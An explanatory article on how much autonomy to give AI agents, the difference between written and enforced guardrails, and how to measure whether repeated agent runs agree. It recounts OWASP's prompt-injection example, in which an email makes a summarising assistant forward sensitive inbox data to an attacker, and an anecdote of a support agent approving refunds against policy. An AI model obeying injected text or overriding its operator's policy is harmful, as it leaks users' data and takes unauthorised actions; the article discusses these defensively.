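# How much autonomy to give an AI agent for a task, and what guardrails do to reproducibility

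## What it means to give an agent autonomy

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until it stops. Agents fix software, shop online and answer customers' complaints. An agent's autonomy is how much it may decide and do without a person's approval. Someone always sets that amount, even if only by accepting a product's defaults. It affects how much damage a mistake can do and how closely one run of a task, from start to finish, resembles the next.

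Too much autonomy is a known security problem. In September 2026, OWASP (2026), a community that publishes guidance on software security, revised its list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models, drawing on thousands of real incidents. It ranked "excessive agency", its name for an agent with more tools, permissions or independence than the job needs, third. Too little autonomy is also a problem, since an agent that stops for consent at every step leaves much of the work with the person.

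### The agent loop

A hypothetical online shop receives 1,000 refund requests a month and gives them to an agent. The agent has four tools for reading orders, reading the refund policy, issuing refunds and sending emails. One customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, set out the loop that drives Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The refund agent would run in the same way:

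1. The harness, which is the software around the model, puts together a prompt. It contains the shop's instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's message.
2. From this prompt the model produces either a final message or a request for a tool call. A tool call consists of a tool's name and its arguments, here "read order" and the order number.
3. The harness runs the call and appends the result to the prompt: one kettle, $40, delivered nine days ago.
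4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, which requests another call. Over the next few rounds the agent reads the policy, issues a $40 refund and emails the customer.
5. When the model produces a message with no tool call in it, the loop ends.

The model produces text requesting a refund, and the harness turns that text into a payment, so the model never has direct access to the shop's bank account. Anyone who wants to control an agent can add a check between the request and the action.

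An agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it stops, as Bolin points out, and those calls change things along the way. In the refund case, the refund goes out during step 4. A closing message that the complaint is resolved doesn't show whether the agent ever opened the policy, but the trajectory, the ordered record of what the agent and its tools did in one run, does. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the entire trajectory, not only the final result.

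### Capability, autonomy, action space and permissions

People who call an agent "powerful" may mean any of four things, and a team that wants a safer agent has to know which of them to change.

| | What it concerns | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the agent can do well | It understands a complaint and applies the policy correctly |
| Autonomy | What it may do without a person deciding or approving | It issues refunds alone, or a clerk approves each one |
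| Action space | Which tool calls it is technically able to make | Calls to the four tools, with any arguments they accept |
| Permissions | What the accounts behind the tools allow | The refund tool's account can pay refunds and nothing else |

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. It defines five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. In a hypothetical trial, a shop's strong model might decide 99 out of 100 old refund requests correctly, and the shop could still have a clerk approve every refund it proposes. This would limit the model's autonomy without making it less capable. The shop might require approval because old requests are a poor guide to future customers who try to fool the agent.

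The opposite mistake is to give a weak agent too much autonomy. Suppose a cheaper model misreads the delivery date in about 200 of the shop's 1,000 monthly requests (again, invented figures). If the shop lets it issue refunds alone, nobody will check its decisions before the money is paid. The same model could sort incoming requests by product unsupervised and do little harm. The essay likewise allows a less capable agent to work alone on simple, well-scoped tasks. Whether an agent has too much autonomy therefore depends on the task and the harm an error would do, as well as on the model.

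Autonomy can also be high where the action space is tiny. The essay's example is an agent that can only call a calculator but runs continuously in the background, processing large numbers of calculations without supervision. An agent that has many tools but stops to ask for feedback has a wider action space and less autonomy. The essay uses "agency" to mean only the breadth of tools, whereas OWASP's "excessive agency" also covers permissions and autonomy.

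One example in OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* separates these things well. A developer builds an assistant to summarise a person's incoming email, and picks a mail plugin that can also send messages. An attacker then sends an email with instructions in it meant for the model, a trick known as prompt injection. The model follows them, searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. The developer could have prevented this in several ways:

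- A plugin that only reads mail would have narrowed the action space.
- A read-only login to the mail service would have narrowed the permissions, so that the service refused to send anything, whatever the plugin asked.
- A rule that the user must press "send" on every message would have reduced the autonomy.

The mail assistant can still do its job without the ability to send mail, because summarizing doesn't require it. The refund agent is harder to restrict because paying refunds is its job. The shop cannot remove the refund tool, so it has to rely on narrow permissions and limits on what the agent may pay out on its own. Permissions also matter when no tool appears to use them. If the account behind "read order" can also edit orders, a fault in that tool could change an order.

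### Where the idea comes from

Engineers were grading autonomy long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their ten levels of automation run from full human control to a computer acting on its own. The levels became widely influential, and Sheridan later remarked with some concern that people had taken them more seriously than expected. However, a single scale gives a whole system one grade. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. For example, a refund agent could look up orders and policies unaided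 and leave the choice to a clerk. They also warned that automation changes human activity rather than just replacing it, as when a clerk who used to decide refunds now checks a machine's decisions.

The degree of autonomy can also change during a task. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) studied agents that hand decisions to a person and take them back as the situation changes. Earlier researchers had proposed handing over a decision when uncertainty was high, when there was a risk of significant harm, when the agent lacked the ability to decide, or when asking had a higher expected benefit. Scerri and colleagues worked with Electric Elves, a team of software assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered meals for a research group at the University of Southern California for over six months. The users knew more than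 the assistants did, but interruptions took up their time and they did not always reply. A rigid choice between asking and acting failed badly, so the researchers had the assistants plan sequences, such as trying to decide, then announcing a delay to buy time, then asking the user. Some users wanted firmer control, so the researchers added safety constraints that let a user forbid or require particular actions.

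### Guardrails, written limits and enforced limits

Those constraints were an early form of guardrail, which is a check outside the agent's own reasoning that can block, change or hold an action. Suppose the refund agent asks to pay $400 for the $40 kettle. Before any money moves, a guardrail in the harness could refuse the call, cut the amount to $40, or hold the payment until a clerk has seen it. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that control robots, draws on an older distinction between blocking a forbidden action beforehand and penalising it afterwards. OWASP makes a related distinction, listing activity logs and rate limits as measures that reduce damage but do not prevent it.

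A written limit is a constraint stated in instructions, and it holds only if the model follows it. The shop might write "Refund only orders delivered in the last 30 days" in the prompt. An enforced limit is a constraint that software or permissions apply regardless of what the model decides. To enforce the same rule, the refund tool would look up the delivery date itself and reject older orders. Both limits give the same result on an ordinary request, but only the enforced one still holds if the model miscounts the days or accepts a customer's claim that a manager has already agreed to an exception.

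Digital Today reported an account by Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM, of a customer service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds by itself. This is one executive's anecdote, but the mechanism is fairly clear, since an agent can ignore a policy only if nothing outside the agent enforces it.

Codex has both kinds of limit. Its prompt describes the sandbox, a restricted environment with rules on which files a command may change and whether it can reach the network. Software enforces the sandbox, but Bolin explains that it does so only for the Codex tool that runs shell commands. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own guardrails. A person who skimmed the prompt could easily think the sandbox covered those tools too.

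OWASP advises developers to have the downstream system, which for the shop is the payment service, check that every request is authorised, instead of relying on the model to decide what it may do. Qin and colleagues add that constraints buried in prompts and agent loops are hard to audit and to adapt when the agent moves to a new setting.

Enforcement has gaps too. In 1,000 randomised simulation trials, the outside layer that Qin and colleagues built intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions. Software can also enforce only what it can check. The refund tool can compare dates and amounts, but it cannot verify that the kettle arrived cracked. Either the model, guided by its written instructions, or a person has to judge that.

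### Reproducibility and reliability

Reproducibility is how closely repeated runs of the same task from the same starting state agree, in outcome or in steps. Reliability is how much people can depend on an agent to do the task correctly, run after run, without serious harm. The two are easy to confuse because unreliable agents are often erratic, though not always.

Suppose the invented shop cut its refund period from 60 days to 30 but left the old policy document where the agent reads it. The agent will now refund a 45-day-old order every time anyone runs that request, so its outcome is reproducible but wrong. With the correct policy in place, the agent might handle the cracked kettle by reading the order and then the policy in one run, and in another by opening the policy first, checking the order twice and wording the email differently. It correctly refunds $40 both times. Where a task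 has only one right answer, a highly reliable agent will also reproduce its outcomes, though not necessarily its steps.

Agreement between runs alone is not evidence that an agent is correct. Suppose each request has two possible answers, refund or refuse, and the agent gives the right one with probability *p*, independently on each run. Two runs agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 when *p* is 0.9, and the total is the same when *p* is 0.1. Someone who compares runs without knowing the correct answer therefore cannot tell an agent that is right nine times in ten from one that is wrong nine times in ten.

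Recent research treats reproducibility, which it calls consistency, as one component of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists it with robustness (how the agent copes when conditions change), predictability (whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (how severe its failures are). All four are independent of raw capability, so a team that switches to a stronger model has to test them again. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory.

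People need these properties to different degrees. An auditor who asks why one customer got a refund and another did not will want the same facts to lead to the same decision, with a trajectory that shows how the agent reached it. Testers want the steps to repeat as well, because an intermittent fault is hard to find and even harder to confirm as fixed. Researchers comparing two agents can tolerate variation between runs if they repeat each task enough times to measure it and other teams can get similar results. The customer with the cracked kettle needs reliability, which means getting the right refund whatever steps the agent takes.

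## How to measure whether repeated runs agree

Measuring agreement between runs requires running the same task more than once, which many evaluations don't do. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that related work often reports only the average success rate of one attempt, and too often calculates it from a single run. One run per task doesn't show whether an agent always solves the same 90% of tasks or solves each task 90% of the time.

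### Running the same task several times

The hypothetical shop could test its refund agent on 50 old requests (an invented number) as follows:

1. Fix the configuration: the model version, the prompt, the tools, the policy document and the harness.
2. Build a test copy of the order and payment systems, save its state, and restore that state before every run.
3. Run each request *K* times, for example five, and keep every trajectory.
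4. Compare the runs of each request on outcome, order of tools, arguments, final text and cost, with a separate score for each.
5. Calculate the scores for each request first, and average over the requests afterwards.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong. If the agent refunds the kettle in the first run and nobody restores the order, the second run starts from an order that already shows a refund. A good agent would then refuse to refund it again, and the two runs would appear to disagree. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of 507 business tasks, some of them refunds. They avoided this problem by resetting the database and opening a separate tool session for every attempt. However, a second language model played the customer, and its replies varied between attempts, so the conversations were slightly different rather than exact repeats. The shop could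 get closer to an exact repeat by replaying the customer's original messages.

The results apply only to the configuration that produced them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* advises teams to document every change to a prompt, policy, model or tool and to retest whatever the change affects. A team can also test the effect of a single change, for example by running the same tasks with and without a guardrail to see how it affects reproducibility.

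### Success over several runs: pass@k and pass^k

Let *p* be the agent's chance of success on one run of a particular task, and suppose that the runs are independent. Two measures describe *k* runs of that task:

- pass@k, the chance that at least one run succeeds, is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.
- pass^k, the chance that all *k* runs succeed, is *p*ᵏ.

When *p* is 0.9, pass@5 is 0.99999 and pass^5 is 0.59. pass@k is useful when someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, as with code that must pass a set of tests. The shop can't do this with refunds, because a wrong payment has already gone out by the time the agent tries again, so pass^k is the better measure.

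Agents with the same average success rate can differ in pass^k. Consider three invented agents that each succeed in 90 per cent of runs:

| Agent | Success on individual requests | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on every request | 0.9⁵ = 0.59 |
| B | 100% on half the requests, 80% on the other half | (1 + 0.8⁵) / 2 = 0.66 |
| C | 100% on nine-tenths of requests, 0% on the rest | 0.90 |

Agent C may be the easiest to deploy if the shop can recognise the failing tenth of requests in advance and send them to a clerk.

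The table also shows why the shop should calculate scores per request before averaging. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out that applying the formula to the overall average generally gives a different result. Here it would give 0.59 for all three agents. This is the chance that five randomly drawn requests all succeed when each is run once, whereas pass^5 is about five runs of the same request.

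In practice nobody knows *p* and the shop has to estimate these measures from the runs it has. Suppose the agent gets the kettle refund right in four runs out of five. There are ten ways to pick two of the five runs, and six of those pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. In general, for *s* successes in *N* runs:

- pass^k ≈ C(*s*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)
- pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*N* − *s*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

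C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. A simpler method squares the observed rate of 4/5, which gives 0.64. Milletarì and Kundu show that this method overestimates pass^k on average.

The error can be substantial when *k* is large. Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times and used the simpler method for pass^20, because the unbiased one gives zero for any task with a single failure and so separates models poorly on hard tasks. They report a pass^20 of 17.6 per cent for the model Kimi-K3, but it succeeded in all 20 runs on only 68 of the 507 tasks, so the unbiased method would give 13.4 per cent.

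Plain counts of tasks avoid the problem. Those for four of the models are:

| Model | Average success | Passed all 20 runs | Failed all 20 runs | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 tasks | 106 tasks | 160 tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 | 408 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 4.7% | 0 | 378 | 129 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average, but Kimi-K3 had mixed results on more than three times as many tasks. It also solved more tasks at least once, so it would look like the better model if only pass@20 were measured. Scores on *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, show a similar gap, falling by a factor of two to three from pass@3 to pass^3.

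Five runs per task is a small sample. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of success will still succeed five times out of five about a third of the time. More runs would help with this, but they do not replace more tasks. If a test has *M* tasks and *N* runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average success rate as

(*V* + *W*/*N*) / *M*

where *V* is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and *W* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*). Extra runs reduce only *W*/*N*. In their simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the correct standard error was 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 0.025, which makes the result look about three times as precise as it is. With a budget of 250 runs, the shop would therefore learn more about next month's requests from 50 requests run five times each than from five requests run 50 times each.

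### Outcome consistency

pass^k combines two things, how often the agent succeeds and how steady it is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tries to isolate the steadiness with a score called outcome consistency, which for a single task is

(2*p* − 1)²

The overall score is the average of the task scores. Each task's score is based on the variance of a success-or-failure result, *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 1/4, when *p* is one half. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2*p* − 1)². A task's score therefore ranges from 0, when the agent succeeds half the time, to 1, when it gets the same result every time. The score also equals twice the chance that two runs agree, minus 1. In the earlier example with *p* = 0.9, that chance was 0.82, so the score is 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64.

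Anyone who reuses the metric should take it from the current version of the paper, which corrects a mistake that readers found in the calculation. The February 2026 preprint divided the sample variance of a task's results by *p*(1 − *p*). For success-or-failure data, these differ only by a constant factor, so every task with mixed results got practically the same score, whether the agent had succeeded once in five runs or three times.

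An agent that always fails has *p* = 0 and scores (0 − 1)² = 1, the maximum outcome consistency. GPT-6 Astra and Mistral-Large-3 each got the same result in all 20 runs on 378 of the tasks that Li and colleagues used, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 231 of those tasks and Mistral-Large-3 succeeded on none. Similarly, in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts at each of 18 tasks of one type. Outcome consistency should therefore be reported with the success rate.

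Scoring runs only as success or failure can also hide disagreement. If the refund agent wrongly refuses the kettle refund in one run and pays $400 in the next, both runs are failures, so the score counts them as agreeing. The shop should also compare the end states, such as the amount that left its account.

Small samples push the score up. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0, but calculating *p* from five runs gives an expected score of 0.2. Scores from tests with different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable.

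### Tools, arguments, text and cost

Two runs with the same outcome may have taken different routes. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, compares the order of tools with a score called tool-sequence similarity. For a pair of runs it is

1 − (edit distance / length of the longer sequence)

The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of tool names into the other. Yagubyan averages the score over all pairs of runs.

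The two correct kettle runs described earlier give an example:

- Run 1: read order, read policy, issue refund, send email.
- Run 2: read policy, read order, read order, issue refund, send email.

Run 1 becomes run 2 after two edits, which insert "read policy" at the start and change the original "read policy" to "read order". The longer run has five calls, so the similarity is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* uses the same kind of score and adds a second one that ignores order and compares only how often each type of action occurs. The second score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The two kettle runs score about 0.98 because they use the same four tools in similar proportions.

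Yagubyan's argument consistency compares what the agent passed to the tools in two runs. For calls at the same step, it is the number of argument-value pairs the calls share divided by the number of distinct pairs across both calls. Suppose both runs issue a refund at the same step with the same order number and amount, but one gives the reason as "arrived cracked" and the other as "damaged in transit". The calls share two of four distinct pairs, so the score is 0.5. The score would also be 0.5 if only the amounts differed, at $40 and $400, so the shop should check amounts and order numbers separately from free text.

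Argument consistency also depends partly on order. When two runs call different tools at the same step, that step scores zero, even if one run makes the other's exact call a step later.

The simplest measure of agreement between final texts is the share of pairs of runs whose texts match exactly. Agreement in the use of resources such as money, time or calls to the model requires a measure of spread. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* divides each resource's standard deviation by its mean, averages these ratios and takes exp(−average), so an agent whose ratios average 0.5 scores about 0.61. The calculation uses only successful runs, because a run that fails early may use few resources simply because it didn't finish.

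### What tests of 15 models found

The researchers applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, with five runs per task. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and booking changes. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's choices, to zero where the model allowed it. They warn that this may overstate how reliable agents are in ordinary use.

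*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, although accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost zero on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low across the models. From run to run, agents were much more consistent in the types of action they chose than in the order of those actions. Their use of tokens and computing power also varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA.

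Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. The formula for outcome consistency may also contribute, because it gives a score of 1 to a small model that fails a hard task every time. On GAIA, some models became more consistent as the tasks got harder, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

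The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from April and May 2026. Its finding of slow progress may not hold for all later releases, such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3. In Li and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had mixed results on 334 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on only 129, even though GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was lower (58.3 against 65.4 per cent). This is a single benchmark, but it suggests that consistency can improve a good deal between models even when accuracy does not.

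### Which differences between runs predict errors

Yagubyan tested six models on 19 office tasks such as scheduling meetings and finding emails. Each model ran each task ten times, for 1,140 runs in total. The simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models, which ran at a temperature of 1. All six are older models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

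Average tool-sequence similarity was 0.87 and average argument consistency was 0.69. The agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order, but used different search terms, dates and messages. Final messages matched exactly less than 5 per cent of the time, even when the tool sequences were identical. A test that requires one exact final message would therefore fail most correct runs.

Yagubyan then compared consistency with correctness. Model and task combinations with a sequence similarity of at least 0.90 were correct in 90.2 per cent of runs, compared with 61.2 per cent for the rest. Argument consistency had no significant relationship with correctness. Yagubyan concludes that sequence similarity can indicate reliability when nobody knows the right answers, and that variation in arguments is harmless.

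Both conclusions call for caution. The scoring marked a run as correct only if it had called every tool the task required. An agent that sometimes leaves out a required tool lowers both its sequence similarity and its correctness, so part of the link between them is built into the scoring. Sequence similarity, like any measure of agreement, also cannot detect a mistake that the agent repeats in every run. The scoring checked only selected arguments against expected patterns, and much of the variation in arguments was in wording that could differ without harm, whereas a different refund amount could do harm.

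The study also found that 60 per cent of first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps, and it recommends monitoring those steps. But even the hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average, so there were few later steps where runs could first differ. The figure may not hold for agents that make hundreds of calls.

### Does wording matter more than the choice of model?

Four of the 19 tasks were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." Argument consistency was 0.52 on the vague tasks and 0.72 on the clearly specified ones, while sequence similarity was 0.79 and 0.89, respectively. Yagubyan concludes that clarifying a task improves consistency more than switching models does.

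The claim rests on two effect sizes for argument consistency, *d* = 0.74 for ambiguity and η² = 0.08 for the choice of model, which are on different scales. Cohen's *d* is the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations. η² is the share of the total variation a factor accounts for, so it cannot exceed 1. For two groups of equal size, an η² of 0.08 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.6, which is not far below the 0.74 for ambiguity.

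The comparison can also go the other way. If a fraction *q* of the tasks is ambiguous, then

η² = *q*(1 − *q*)*d*² / (1 + *q*(1 − *q*)*d*²)

With *q* = 4/19 and *d* = 0.74, this gives 0.083. On the same scale, ambiguity and the choice of model therefore account for about the same share of the variation in arguments. The averages are consistent with this, since they ranged from 0.57 to 0.81 across models, a wider gap than between vague and clear tasks.

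For the order of tools, the choice of model appears to matter more than ambiguity, with an η² of 0.15 compared with about 0.05 (converted from *d* = 0.58). Much of the difference between models comes from Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 0.71 while the others scored between 0.87 and 0.92.

A more basic limitation is that the study did not give the agents vague and clear versions of the same task. The vague tasks were different tasks, so their results may have varied more for other reasons, such as having several good solutions. It remains plausible that clearer instructions help, but the shop would have to test this by running the same requests under two versions of its prompt. It should compare models as well.

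### When the steps should vary

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* accepts the objection that people don't always want an agent to repeat its steps. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is a poor one, and an agent that can take several routes may cope better when one is blocked. The paper suggests leaving trajectory consistency out of the overall score where flexibility is useful. Li and colleagues go further and check mainly the final state of the database, so any route to the right state can pass.

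An agent can reach the right result by unacceptable steps. An agent that fills orders might charge the customer's card before checking the stock in one run and after checking it in another. If something interrupts the agent between these steps, only the run that charged first can leave the customer paying for an item the shop doesn't have. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* counts a correct answer that follows from invalid reasoning as a failure, because the same reasoning may give a wrong answer next time.

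The shop can address both concerns by deciding which steps matter and leaving the rest to the agent. It might require the agent to read the order and the policy before issuing a refund, and to issue at most one refund per request. Both kettle runs follow these rules, although their sequence similarity is only 0.6. A run that issues the refund before reading the policy breaks them, even if the customer gets the right $40. The share of runs that follow the rules is then more useful to the shop than the similarity score.

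## Why runs of the same task differ

Runs of the same task differ for four main reasons. The model generates its words partly at random, and the servers that run it make tiny rounding errors that vary with traffic. The orders, policies and dates that the agent reads can change between runs. Many tasks also have several acceptable routes, so a small early difference can lead to a different method or even a different answer. Each cause needs its own remedy. Using the same random numbers in every run, for example, does not prevent changes to the order database.

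### Random sampling

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

Here *zᵢ* is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature. The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities.

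*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer support agent with four possible next actions. For simplicity, it treats each action as a single token.

| Next action | Score | Probability at *T* = 0.5 | At *T* = 1 | At *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask a question | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
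| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

If all 1,000 of the hypothetical shop's monthly requests had these scores, about 19 customers would get a denial at temperature 1 before the agent had read anything. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software usually takes the token with the highest score. Every run would then begin by looking up the order.

One different token can change the rest of a run, because the model generates each token based on the ones before it. A different tool call also returns different information.

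Using the same seed for each run removes the differences caused by sampling. Computers draw "random" numbers from a formula, and the seed is the starting value that determines the sequence. Hydari and Iqbal provide code that runs two copies of GPT-2, a small early model, on an ordinary processor with the same seed. The copies generate identical text even though both sample.

Commercial services offer less control. Some accept a seed but promise only a best effort to repeat the same output, and *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that current frontier models may not accept a temperature setting. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore advises teams to record both the settings they requested and those that reached the provider.

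### Numerical effects in model servers

The same prompt often gives different text even at temperature 0, where there is no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports a test in which a large Qwen3 model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

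The differences start with rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

Model servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which numbers are added. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. When a request is alone, the chip may split the sum between two processors and compute (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). When there are four requests, there is enough work for both processors without splitting the sum, so one of them adds *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in sequence. The token scores then differ slightly, which can change the choice between two almost tied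 tokens.

The answer a customer gets depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result each time, which is evidence against the common explanation that answers differ because the chip's many cores finish in an unpredictable order.

Numerical differences can also arise without other traffic. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports differences even when requests were sent one at a time, and traces them to caching, in which a server reuses earlier calculations for the start of a prompt. Agents probably meet this often, since the harness resends a growing prompt at every step. The paper also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the software running the model changed.

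Batch-invariant computation solves the batching problem by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. But in a speed test on a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab's improved version took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 62 per cent longer. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the team behind SGLang, a program for serving models, later reduced the slowdown to about 34 per cent.

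The slowdown can be much greater on large, busy systems. Zhao and colleagues measured drops of up to 74 per cent in throughput, the work completed per second. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needs identical results can slow down every request in its batch, and that throughput fell by 56 per cent in one such case.

Newer methods add less delay. CoRun, a system from Zhao and colleagues, processes each prompt separately, then pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries while it generates the answers. One step of text generation took 19.4 milliseconds with standard software, 88.4 with batch-invariant software and 32.6 with CoRun. CoRun's reproducibility guarantee holds only while the model weights, hardware, software and division of work between chips stay the same.

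A team that rents a model from a provider cannot install any of this itself. If it needs exact repeats, it could run a model on its own machine, one request at a time. *Causal Agent Replay* found that a model run this way with a fixed seed replays exactly.

### How a small difference spreads

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measures how much these effects matter to agents, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems that automated tests check. The study put three models in two harnesses each and ran every combination ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at the model's recommended temperature, for a total of 60,000 trajectories.

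The benchmark success rate varied between runs, with a gap of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten. Setting the temperature to 0 never reduced the standard deviation and sometimes increased it.

Runs diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens. For DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 delayed the first difference from a median of the 5th token to the 56th, but did not prevent it.

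One task involved the Paginator class in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Two runs of Qwen3-32B on this task at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched only one file, without checking that it was the right one, and inserted its code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, examined the code more carefully and fixed the problem.

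These differences make small improvements hard to detect. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the true difference between two agents, the standard formula for the number of full benchmark runs each agent needs is

*n* ≈ 15.7 σ²/δ²

This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The median σ was 1.5 points, so detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. Smaller tests need more runs because their scores vary more. If the outcomes of the shop's 50 requests were as uncertain as those of these coding tasks, σ would be √10 times larger, or nearly 5 points.

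### A changing environment

Even a perfectly repeatable model will act differently if it receives different information. The shop's kettle arrived nine days before the customer complained, so the agent correctly refunds it in the first run. If someone reruns the request four weeks later using the current date, 37 days have passed since delivery, and the agent correctly refuses because the refund period is 30 days.

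Hydari and Iqbal list other things that can change, including retrieved documents, the agent's memory, its available tools and whether a tool responds in time. A team that wants to test the agent alone has to keep all of these constant.

The model can also change between runs, because a general model name may later point to a newer model. Customers can pin a version by requesting a dated release by its exact name, but this isn't always possible. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, tested whether agents claimed to find patterns in simulated financial data that had none. OpenAI offered two of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, only under undated names. When testing a new instruction, Liu therefore interleaved runs of these models with and without it. Without the instruction, the rates of false claims were 20 and 41 per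 cent, close to the original 16 and 44 per cent, so a silent change of model was unlikely to explain the instruction's much larger effect.

A virtual clock deals with dates and deadlines by giving the agent and its tools a simulated time. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) used one for 33 tasks involving things like web links that expire. A single seed also controlled every random element in the simulated tools, such as the order of items and small delays, so the same seed always produced the same task. To check the environment, the researchers wrote a correct solution for each task and ran it with ten seeds, and all 330 attempts passed.

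The only remaining real-time constraint was each agent's limit of 600 seconds per attempt. A slow model server could still make an otherwise successful attempt fail, so the shop should record timeouts separately from wrong decisions.

### What recording and replay can prove

Another way to keep the environment constant is to record a run and replay it. During the original run, software saves everything the model and tools return. In the replay, it supplies the saved results instead of calling the model and tools again. *Good to Go* (2026) traces the idea to debugging tools and to web tests that store a server's responses.

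Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, replay recorded runs to test changes to an agent's software. A full replay makes no calls to the model, and 20 replays gave exactly the same result. Their tool can also replay part of a run and execute the rest with new code. They tried this on six recorded failures, with simulated model calls, and in every case the tests failed on faulty code and passed on safe code.

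Suppose the shop's agent once refunded $400 for the $40 kettle. Engineers add a guardrail, replay the run up to the refund request, and pass that request to the guardrail. If the guardrail blocks the payment, they know it stops this particular request.

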